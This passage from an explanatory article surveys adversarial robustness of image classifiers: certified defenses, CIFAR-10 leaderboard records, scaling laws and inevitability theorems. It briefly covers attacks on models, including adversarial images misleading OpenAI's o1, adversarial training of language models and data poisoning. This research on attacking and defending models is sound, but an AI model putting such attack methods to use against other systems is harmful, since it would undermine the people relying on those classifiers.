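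Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and calculated a lower bound on p that had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This took 15 seconds per picture for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, which has much larger pictures and 1,000 classes. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if the network puts all 100,000 in the same class, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

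The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, and the certificate depends on counting votes rather than on a failed search for adversarial examples, so a masked gradient can't produce a false certificate. The method lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognize very noisy pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a distance of 3.0, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

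Smoothing is also poorly suited to the standard ℓ∞ budget, which allows ℓ2 distances of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. With σ at 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius it can certify is about 0.95. With σ at 0.5, the winning label would need about 99.975% of the votes to certify a radius of 1.74.

### The record on CIFAR-10

Comparing defenses requires a common test. Most researchers use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack became popular because it combines different kinds of attack and automatically checks that they have converged. Three of the attacks follow gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where a gradient is useless.

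RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack but replaces the score if anyone finds a stronger attack. One entry, a network with an added component based on differential equations, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples made using the network its developers had started from. The table shows how the best RobustBench score at 8/255 has risen.

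| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | More varied training pictures | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
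| 2023 | Modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points up to 2020 and by about 8 points in the next four years. Much of the gain came from extra training data. The 2020 record holders also trained a network of the same design without the extra photographs, and it reached 57.14%, almost nine points less. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the later records relied on pictures from generative models.

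Clean accuracy rose over the same period, so researchers did not gain robustness by giving up more and more of it. But when Bunzel compared 96 of the robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were still 7.59 points less accurate on clean pictures on average. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap was 17.47 points, and the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

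Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network is an AutoAttack score. That network is the 2024 record holder with an extra operation, MeanSparse, added after training. An attack using BPDA, the technique that Athalye and colleagues devised for shattered gradients, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The higher score, briefly a record, came from the same kind of mistake that misled researchers in 2018. The network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so there is no evidence that the addition helps.

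The 2024 record still stood on RobustBench's list in April 2026. That may partly be because fewer defenses are being submitted, since the newest ones listed are from 2024. A defense in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) detects suspicious pictures and removes noise from them. It reached 67.53% against its authors' own adaptive attack, close to the best adversarially trained networks of the same design, but other detection-based defenses have done badly once outsiders attacked them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved.

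### How much of this anyone can prove

Interval bound propagation is a common way to certify a network for the ℓ∞ budget. It gives each pixel value a range, from 8/255 below its actual value to 8/255 above, and calculates the resulting range for every later number, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, no permitted change can fool the network. But the ranges widen at every layer and usually become too wide to prove anything, so researchers train networks to keep them narrow, which lowers accuracy.

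Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used an adversarially trained network to guide the training of a certifiable one. At 8/255, the certifiable network had a certified accuracy of 35.84% and a clean accuracy of 53.69%, the best result for networks of the usual type. SortNet, an older design that mathematically limits how fast the output can change with the input, has a higher certified accuracy of 40.39%. Certification is much easier at small budgets, and at 2/255 their method certified 65.08% of pictures.

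For the ℓ2 distance, *LipNeXt* (2026) lists earlier rate-limiting networks with clean accuracies of around 85% and certified accuracies of up to 53.3% at a distance of 108/255, or about 0.42. The 20 networks on RobustBench for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, which tests robustness but doesn't prove it.

The true robust accuracy of the certified network from Melis and colleagues must lie between 35.84%, the share of pictures proven robust, and 36.69%, the share on which AutoAttack failed. The network that guided its training did better against AutoAttack, at 41.99%, but a verification program could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds. The 2024 record holder is far larger than either network, and its 73.71% is also only an upper bound. Adversarial training has held up well under attack, so I don't expect that figure to collapse,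 but the gap between 73.71% and 40.39% partly reflects the limits of what people know how to verify.

### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether scaling up adversarial training would be enough to solve the problem. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from generative models at seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 (the worst) to 1.65 (the best). FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, and 0 is a perfect match. The study took 238 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

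They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and A and B are constants. The small exponents make progress expensive. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. Computation grows with the product of N and D, so halving both takes roughly 370 times as much.

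The last term, 0.48, remains however large the network and the dataset become. To convert losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line to the results of their trained networks:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The predicted plateau of about 90% accuracy, which corresponds to a loss of 0.48, is a rough figure for an ideal case. It depends on the details of the fit. A second version of the formula, fitted to all seven levels of picture quality, has a loss floor of 0.52, which the same straight line converts to 87%. With synthetic pictures about as good as the best in the study, the first version has a floor of 0.56, or about 84%.

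This curve yields the estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, several hundred million times the 10²¹ or so that the record network used. The estimate applies to one family of networks and one training recipe, and the study found savings even within that recipe. Earlier record-holding networks were too large and were trained on too few pictures. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures, scored 71.59%, about a point more than a previous record holder with 267 million weights and the same computing budget. But savings of this size are far smaller than a factor of several hundred million.

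Scale alone also improves robustness slowly in other image models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that ten times as much training data lowered attack success by only 3.2% on average, while making the model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%.

Text classifiers look more promising. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training of language models as spam classifiers, with a target of less than 10% attack success. Larger models needed more compute to reach the target, but a smaller share of the compute used in their original training, from about 0.3% for the smallest model down to 0.03% for the largest. Training against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any model size. This is one narrow task with a limited attacker, but it suggests that the poor scaling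 on CIFAR-10 is not a general law.

Another defense is to use more computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. McDonald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pictures designed to fool another system misled OpenAI's o1 on 46% of attempts, and longer reasoning reduced this only to 39%. In their own tests, extra computation helped mainly when the model had already undergone adversarial training, so it seems to supplement that training more than replace it.

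### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

The predicted plateau could have come from a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people could do better. AutoAttack had fooled their record-setting network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the altered versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labeled the originals.

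The people averaged about 64% on the altered pictures. The study assumed they would have labeled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, which would bring their average over the full test set to 90.46%. This is close to the 90% plateau, though the spread between versions of the formula suggests that some of the agreement is luck.

For several reasons, 90.46% shouldn't be read as a precise limit. All three people tested had worked on the project. Their accuracy on the altered pictures was about 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognize even without an attack. The figure also doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would best fool a person.

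A stricter count avoids part of this problem. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label. For example, the attack had turned a horse into something that looks like a dog. The attack often had to draw part of another animal to fool this network, whereas a change that looks like faint noise can fool an ordinary one.

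Marking such an answer wrong makes little sense. Without the invalid pictures, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions a related criticism, that AutoAttack can alter pictures so much that the changes are easy to detect.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow, has taken a lot of compute, and has aimed at a partly mistaken target. An ordinary network scores 0% under these attacks. Adversarial training reached 44% at its first serious attempt and almost 74% seven years later, and about 90% may be the most that the present test allows. Anyone who counts only the broken defenses would miss this progress. But the remaining gap is large, and no known method closes it with a realistic amount of compute.

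### Other budgets and other kinds of change

Progress on one perturbation budget may also overstate progress on the problem people care about. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes made by the attack used in training, and a certificate covers only the distance in its theorem. Neither is evidence that the network can resist a sticker on a stop sign, or even large changes to a few pixels.

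*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, rather than at a single budget. The curves of different defenses cross, so their ranking depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 distance, 17 defenses moved at least five places, and on ImageNet with ℓ∞ distance all ten moved at least two. The paper's combination of attacks also came at least as close to the worst case as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defenses for ℓ∞ distance, so some of the published figures may still fall a little.

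Changing the type of distance matters more. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several distance measures and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Zimmerli and colleagues studied changes that no such distance describes well, and found that adversarial training helped networks cope with variations in structure but not in color.

Average accuracy can also hide weak spots within the standard budget. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) mislabeled training pictures that were already close to being misclassified. They then adversarially trained a network on the full dataset, 1% of which was these pictures, and attacked it to make it predict the correct labels. The attack succeeded on 91.10% of the planted pictures that the network had learned to mislabel, compared with a usual attack success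 rate of 36.82%. The comparison is a little unfair, because everything else the network has learned about cats makes it easier to change a mislabeled cat back to "cat". The result is better evidence that robustness varies greatly from picture to picture than that an attacker could fool the network on 91% of some natural group of pictures.

These results limit what a high score at 8/255 means, but the methods are not tied to one budget. A programmer can train against a different attack if someone can specify which changes to an input should not affect its label, though nobody has done this for photographs in general.

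## How the inevitability theorems work

By 2018 attackers had broken most published defenses, and several groups of theorists asked whether any defense could work. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) cite the broken defenses as their motivation in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* They and others proved that for some kinds of data, almost every input has an adversarial example, whatever the classifier. The proofs use only the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and assume nothing about neural networks or training, so they also apply to future classifiers and to people who classify the same data.

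### Almost everything is near the equator

The simplest proof is for inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Photographs don't lie on such a sphere, but this case shows the mechanism with the least algebra.

A point on the unit sphere in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. The squares average 1/n, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. For n = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 0.018. We can call one coordinate the height and the points at height zero the equator. Nearly every point has a height within a few multiples of 0.018 of zero, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. Because the sphere looks the same from every direction, this holds for any equator.

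The ε-expansion of a set is the set plus every point within distance ε of it. On an ordinary globe, expanding the southern hemisphere by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees of latitude, raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same expansion raises the share to more than 99.9999%, because almost all of the surface lies near the equator.

A classifier's regions needn't look like hemispheres, but isoperimetric inequalities apply to sets of any shape. The classical inequality states that of all shapes enclosing a given volume, the ball has the smallest surface. Paul Lévy proved a version for the sphere, in which no set covering half of it grows less under ε-expansion than a hemisphere does. A set scattered in many pieces has more edge and grows faster. So any set that covers at least half of a high-dimensional sphere covers almost all of it after a small expansion. This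 is an example of concentration of measure.

### The sphere theorem in four steps

Shafahi and colleagues consider several classes, each with its own probability density on the sphere, and a classifier that gives every point exactly one label. Take the class "cat" and suppose that the classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat". (At most one class can violate this condition.)

1. The region that the classifier does not label "cat" covers at least half of the sphere.
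2. Expand that region by ε. By the isoperimetric inequality, the result covers at least as much as an expanded hemisphere, which is at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. A cat is safe only if the classifier labels it "cat" and also labels everything within ε of it "cat". The safe points are exactly those outside the expanded region, so they cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
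4. Cats may be more common among the safe points than elsewhere. Let V be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. A random cat is then safe with a probability of at most V times the safe share.

A random cat is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

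$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

If the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere, V is 1. V is 2 if the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, and 100 if over a hundredth of it.

With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 2, the exponent is about −15.4 and the exponential about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that a cat is safe is therefore at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so more than 99.9999% of cats are unsafe. The attacker moves a cat by at most 0.1, while two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.57 apart, a quarter of the way round. No amount of training data or computation helps, because step 2 holds for every way of dividing up the sphere.

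### How a slightly smaller class escapes

With V = 2, cats could fill the northern hemisphere. Suppose they are instead confined to a cap, the points within 84 degrees of the north pole, and dogs to the matching cap around the south pole. The change would hardly be noticeable on a globe, because only a strip 12 degrees wide around the equator would be empty.

In 3,072 dimensions, however, that strip contains almost the entire surface. Each cap covers only about 3 billionths of the sphere, so V rises from 2 to about 300 million. The formula then gives a lower bound of roughly −40 on the unsafe share, which is vacuous (it rules nothing out) because a share can't be negative.

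A robust classifier exists in this case, although a vacuous bound doesn't prove that one does. The classifier labels everything north of the equator "cat" and everything south of it "dog". Every cat is at least 6 degrees, or 0.105 radians, from the equator, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't move one across it, and robust accuracy is 100%.

A change that would be trivial in three dimensions thus moves the best possible robust accuracy from nearly zero to perfect. The outcome depends on V, which is extremely sensitive to small gaps between classes. Data like the two caps is small-volume data, meaning that its probability is packed into a tiny part of the space. Some papers call such data "concentrated", which can be confused with concentration of measure. Concentration of measure makes robustness harder, whereas small volume makes it possible.

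### From the sphere to the cube

Pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube with n dimensions, where the proof needs a different tool. No single shape expands most slowly in a cube, since the answer depends on the volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by borrowing a result about the normal distribution. There the slowest-growing set is always a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. (A flat boundary was also the worst case in the proof behind randomized smoothing.)

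The normal distribution's cumulative distribution function, Φ, turns a normally distributed number into one spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applying Φ to every coordinate turns a cloud of normally distributed points into points spread evenly through the cube. Its slope is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two points end up at most 0.4 times as far apart as they started. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore captures at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding set by √(2π)·ε, about 2.5ε, in the original cloud.

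Let U be the peak density of a class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If the classifier gives at most half of the cube that class's label, the unsafe share of the class is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but its proof gives −πε². *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) identifies the extra factor of 2 as a typo.

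The formula holds for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance, since a change with an ℓ2 distance of ε never alters any pixel value by more than ε. But it accounts only for such changes, and an ℓ∞ attacker can do much more. At the standard budget of 8/255, the exponential is almost 1 and 2πε is about 0.2, so the fraction is about 5. Since U is at least 1, the simple form is vacuous at this budget for every distribution of pictures.

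Some of the weakness comes from an approximation in the last step. Without it, the unsafe share is at least

$$1 - U\left[1 - \Phi\left(\alpha + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\right)\right], \qquad \alpha = \Phi^{-1}(1-f)$$

where f is the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to the class. Suppose there are ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, and the classifier gives each label to a tenth as well. Then U is 10, α is 1.28, and √(2π)·8/255 adds 0.08. Since 1 − Φ(1.36) is about 0.087, the theorem guarantees that 13% of each class is unsafe. It leaves room for a robust accuracy of 87%, well above the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 network. With 1,000 classes, the guarantee rises only to about 23%.

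A better proof would not always give a stronger bound. Suppose one pixel value determines a picture's class, "bright" if it is above 0.5 and "dark" if it is below. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can flip the label only if that value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of 6.3% of evenly spread pictures. The tighter formula, with U = 2 and f = 0.5, also gives 6.3%. Shafahi and colleagues mention that such nearly exact cases exist and conclude that proving inevitability for ℓ∞ distance in the cube is inherently harder.

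The theorem is much stronger for ℓ2 distance. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, tiny compared with the cube's diagonal of 55, at least 94% of each of the ten classes would be unsafe if the classes were evenly spread. Actual CIFAR-10 pictures can't be spread this way, because certified networks are provably robust on up to 53.3% of them at a distance of 0.42, which is more than any classifier could achieve on evenly spread classes.

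Shafahi and colleagues also cover an attacker who may change only k pixel values, but by any amount. The unsafe share is then at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For the ten evenly spread classes, changing 153 of the 3,072 values is enough to bring the unsafe share to 99%.

### Errors on concentric spheres

The sphere and cube theorems apply even to a classifier that labels every point correctly. Other theorems start from the mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary inputs and show that most other inputs lie close to one of those mistakes.

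Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task for which they knew the right answer exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which. Comparing the point's distance from the center with 1.15 is a robust solution, because no change smaller than 0.15 can alter the answer.

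They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran a gradient attack that could move only along the sphere, so every altered point kept its original class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

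Their theorem accounts for this. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The proof is again isoperimetric. A set of errors of a given size is farthest from the other points when it forms a single cap around a pole. Even that cap must extend almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

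The researchers trained 60 networks of three very different designs, and those whose error rates they could measure came close to this limit. On this task, the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, so a defense that didn't change the error rate could have added very little robustness. The theorem also bears on the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. In this setting, most errors are close to a correctly classified point, so adversarial examples have no distinguishing trait for a detector to recognize.

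But the theorem places no limit on a model that makes no errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose hidden units squared their inputs learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, the same design still had them, despite an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. Gilmer and colleagues say that even if the result carried over to real data, robustness would remain possible and would just require better generalization. That is a demanding requirement if an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ is still too high.

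Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a perfect boundary, either. When they started the simpler network from one and kept training it, the average loss continued to fall, but the worst-case loss rose sharply and adversarial examples had returned after 1,000 steps.

### Any space with concentration of measure

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that the argument isn't limited to spheres. They use a space's concentration function, α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. In a space with concentration of measure, α(b) falls quickly towards zero as b grows.

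If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of the probability lies within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the set of points farther than b₁ from every error would hold at least half of the probability, and expanding that set by b₁ would leave out at most α(b₁). Since the error rate is greater than α(b₁), the expanded set would include some errors. But then some points in the original set would be within b₁ of an error, a contradiction.

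Once the expanded set contains more than half of the inputs, expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most a share α(b₂) of them. All but a small share of inputs are therefore within b₁ + b₂ of an error. This completes the general proof, and the remaining work is to find α for a particular space.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculated how many bit flips are enough to cause errors in a classifier of random bit strings. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of all 10,000-bit strings, an attacker who can flip up to 117 bits can turn half of the strings into ones the classifier gets wrong, and one who can flip up to 234 bits can do so for 99%.

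Mahloujifar and colleagues list many other spaces to which the theorem applies, including spheres, balls, cubes, normal distributions and the set of all permutations of a list. It also applies to any distribution whose components are independent, if distance is the number of components changed. They remark that natural spaces seem more likely than not to have this property, but they mean spaces that mathematicians find natural. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, since neighboring pixels usually have similar colors.

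Independence is a much better assumption for training sets. The same mathematics applies there to poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm would misclassify a certain picture after training on 1% of the possible sets of 50,000 examples. According to the formula, an attacker who replaces about 680 of the examples with other, correctly labeled ones can raise that share to 99%. The attacker has to know the whole training set and the picture in advance, and the proof shows only that suitable replacements exist.

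### Pictures from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes an assumption that looks more realistic, which is that natural pictures come from a smooth generative model. Such a model typically draws d normally distributed random numbers, called the latent vector, and uses a neural network to turn them into a picture. Smooth means that moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t, for some constant L.

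Any classifier of pictures then also divides up the latent space, because each latent vector gets the label of its picture. Points in that space follow a normal distribution exactly, so the half-space result applies and most latent vectors are close to one with a different label. The generator stretches this short distance by a factor of at most L. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures with a differently labeled one within a distance η is at least

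$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\eta/L)^2}{2}\right)$$

For η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small distance depends on the typical length of a picture, treated as a vector of pixel values. If that length is about √d and L is 1, then 2L is 20% of it for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The theorem therefore guarantees adversarial examples at small distances only if the generator is smooth and uses many random numbers. For CIFAR-10 and a generator with d = 100, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of pictures must have an adversarial example within 10% of a picture's length. Attackers need far smaller changes than that to fool actual networks.

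The generator can itself produce the altered pictures in this theorem. That contradicts the idea behind Defense-GAN, that a generator's own pictures are safe. But a second theorem in the same paper partly supports Defense-GAN's step of replacing each input with the closest picture the generator can produce. If a classifier withstands changes of size r among the generator's own pictures, adding a perfect version of this replacement step makes it withstand any change of size up to r/2.

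Fawzi and colleagues also applied their result, which holds for any classifier, to human vision. It implies that either small changes to natural pictures can fool people, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural pictures.

### What counts as a successful attack

The theorems use two different definitions of an adversarial example, which affects what they prove. Fawzi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's label. Shafahi and colleagues count it as successful if the new label differs from the correct label of the original input, which is equivalent whenever the classifier labeled the original correctly. Neither definition depends on what the altered input shows.

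Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input. Diochnos and colleagues call this the error-region definition and recommend it as the default. They show how it differs from the label-change definition using rules that answer "yes" if certain bits of a string are all 1. Suppose the correct rule checks ten bits and a classifier has learned it perfectly. It takes about five bit flips on average to change the classifier's answer, so its robustness is limited by the label-change definition. By the error-region definition, its robustness is infinite, because each new answer is correct for the new string.

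| Theorem | Assumption about the inputs | Successful attack | Applies to a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Sphere or cube, with limited peak density | Label differs from the original's correct label | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Label changes | Yes |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | Classifier is wrong about the altered input | No |
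| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space with concentration of measure | Classifier is wrong about the altered input | No |

An appendix by Mahloujifar and colleagues gives a label-change version of their theorem too.

The sphere example shows why this matters. Suppose cats fill the northern hemisphere and dogs the southern, and the classifier divides them at the equator, so it is always right. The theorem correctly guarantees that over 99.9999% of cats are unsafe. But an attacker who pushes a cat across the equator has turned it into a dog, and the classifier correctly labels it "dog", so the attack has not fooled it. In this case, the theorem shows that the classes themselves lie extremely close together.

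The same reasoning works for any label-change theorem. The correct labeling of the inputs is itself a classifier, so the theorem applies to it too. If the theorem guarantees that 99% of a class is unsafe at some budget, then the correct label must also change within that budget for 99% of the class. But if changes of a given size hardly ever alter what a picture shows, the correct labeling is a robust classifier, and no theorem of this type can prove that robustness at that budget is impossible. Adversarial examples attracted attention because an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, and label-change theorems cannot explain failures of that kind.

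Error-region theorems avoid this objection because they count only real mistakes. They assume an error rate above zero, but this is a mild assumption in practice because every known image classifier makes some errors. They are therefore the better candidates for explaining why real networks fail, though they still assume that the inputs come from a space with concentration of measure.

### Shared assumptions and ways out

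Despite their differences, the theorems have several assumptions in common:

- The inputs, or the random numbers that generate them, are spread widely over a space with concentration of measure.
- The classifier gives a label to every point in the space, including the vast majority that look like nothing at all.
- Only distance limits the attacker, who may make any change within the budget.
- An adversarial example only has to exist. Nobody needs to be able to find it.

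The first is the most doubtful for photographs. It is also common beyond these four theorems. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found that most derivations rely on simple artificial distributions.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss four ways a real problem might escape their theorems. One is that the peak density U may be enormous. Pictures may lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube that contains it, so the surface would have zero volume and U would be infinite. They answer that adding random noise to every pixel value thickens the surface, and the theorem can then be applied to the noisy pictures.

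That makes U finite, but it may still be too large for the bound to be useful. Noise of up to 8/255 in either direction spreads one picture over a box that fills about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the cube. If a class had 10¹⁰⁰ pictures with separate boxes, U would still be about 10³⁵⁹⁴. The ℓ2 bound would then give no guarantee for ε below about 51, which is almost the length of the cube's diagonal.

Small volume is also the only escape that allows a truly robust classifier, at least under the assumptions of *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). Unlike the other theorems, its main theorem on this point starts from the existence of a robust classifier and shows that at least one class must then have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stress that small volume isn't sufficient, because the classes also have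 to be far enough apart.

The classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube. An attacker could still push an image of a cat into the "don't know" region, so the theorem still holds if "don't know" counts as another label. Whether it should count depends on the use. In a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, an unnecessary "don't know" does much less harm than a wrong label. The detectors of 2017 tried this approach, and their failure shows that the region is hard to draw but doesn't rule out its existence.

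Another option is to compress images before classifying them, for example as JPEGs, which leaves the attacker fewer dimensions to work with. Shafahi and colleagues think this could help if compression loses little accuracy and doesn't raise U much. Athalye and colleagues attacked a published defense of this kind and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Lastly, adversarial examples might exist but take too much computation to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules this out for inputs with independent components by proving that any classifier with a non-negligible error rate can be attacked in time polynomial in the number of components. For other inputs this remains possible in theory, but the record of defenses that hid the gradient gives little reason to count on it.

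Shafahi and colleagues conclude that "the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed one." Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, which depends on the data, the budget and the type of distance. They suspect that this limit may be far lower for complex pictures than intuition suggests. Calculating it would require knowing how densely real photographs are packed in the cube, which they consider impossible to know exactly.

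## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

Researchers don't know exactly how photographs are distributed, but they can use samples to test the theorems' main assumption, that inputs are spread widely over a space with concentration of measure. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budgets, there is fairly strong evidence that concentration of measure is not the main reason networks fail. The evidence that a robust classifier exists is weaker, and none of this evidence shows that anyone can train one.

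### Two opposite meanings of "concentrated"

Papers use "concentrated" both for data with concentration of measure and for data that occupies a small volume. Images spread evenly over the cube have concentration of measure but fill its whole volume.

Data can occupy a tiny volume and still show concentration of measure. This is true of the cats and dogs confined to two caps on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. A classifier that divides them at the equator is perfectly robust to changes of 0.1. But if a classifier mislabels 2% of the cats, concentration of measure inside their cap puts over 99.9% of cats within 0.1 of a mislabeled one. Small volume matters for whether any robust classifier can exist, and concentration of measure determines how vulnerable to small changes a classifier with a given error rate must be.

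### Estimating the limit from samples

Intrinsic robustness is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with a given ordinary error rate could reach on a data distribution. The error rate has to be fixed because, by the error-region definition used here, a classifier that is never wrong is perfectly robust. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong and E_ε its ε-expansion. For an error rate of at least α, intrinsic robustness is

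$$1 - \min_{E:\ \Pr(E)\,\ge\,\alpha} \Pr(E_\varepsilon)$$

The task is to find the error set of the required size that expands least. Searching every possible set is infeasible, and with a finite sample it would also give misleading results. For example, a set of tiny balls around any 5% of the sampled pictures would seem not to expand, but only because the sample is so sparse that hardly any other sampled picture lies within 8/255 of them. Researchers therefore search among simple shapes and check the result on pictures they did not use in the search.

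*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) grouped similar pictures into clusters, covered the densest clusters with boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. The errors therefore fell on unusual pictures, far from most others. On CIFAR-10, the best error set contained 5.94% of the test pictures, and 18.13% after it was expanded by 8/255. A classifier with an error rate of about 6% could therefore have a robust accuracy of about 82%.

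They also compared the limit with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had an ordinary error rate of 12.70% and failed under attack on 52.96% of pictures. For a slightly higher error rate, the best set expanded to only 29.21% of pictures, so concentration of measure could not account for the rest of the failures. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, attacks succeeded against a network on 10.70% of pictures, compared with an estimated minimum of 8.28%, so that network seemed to be near its limit.

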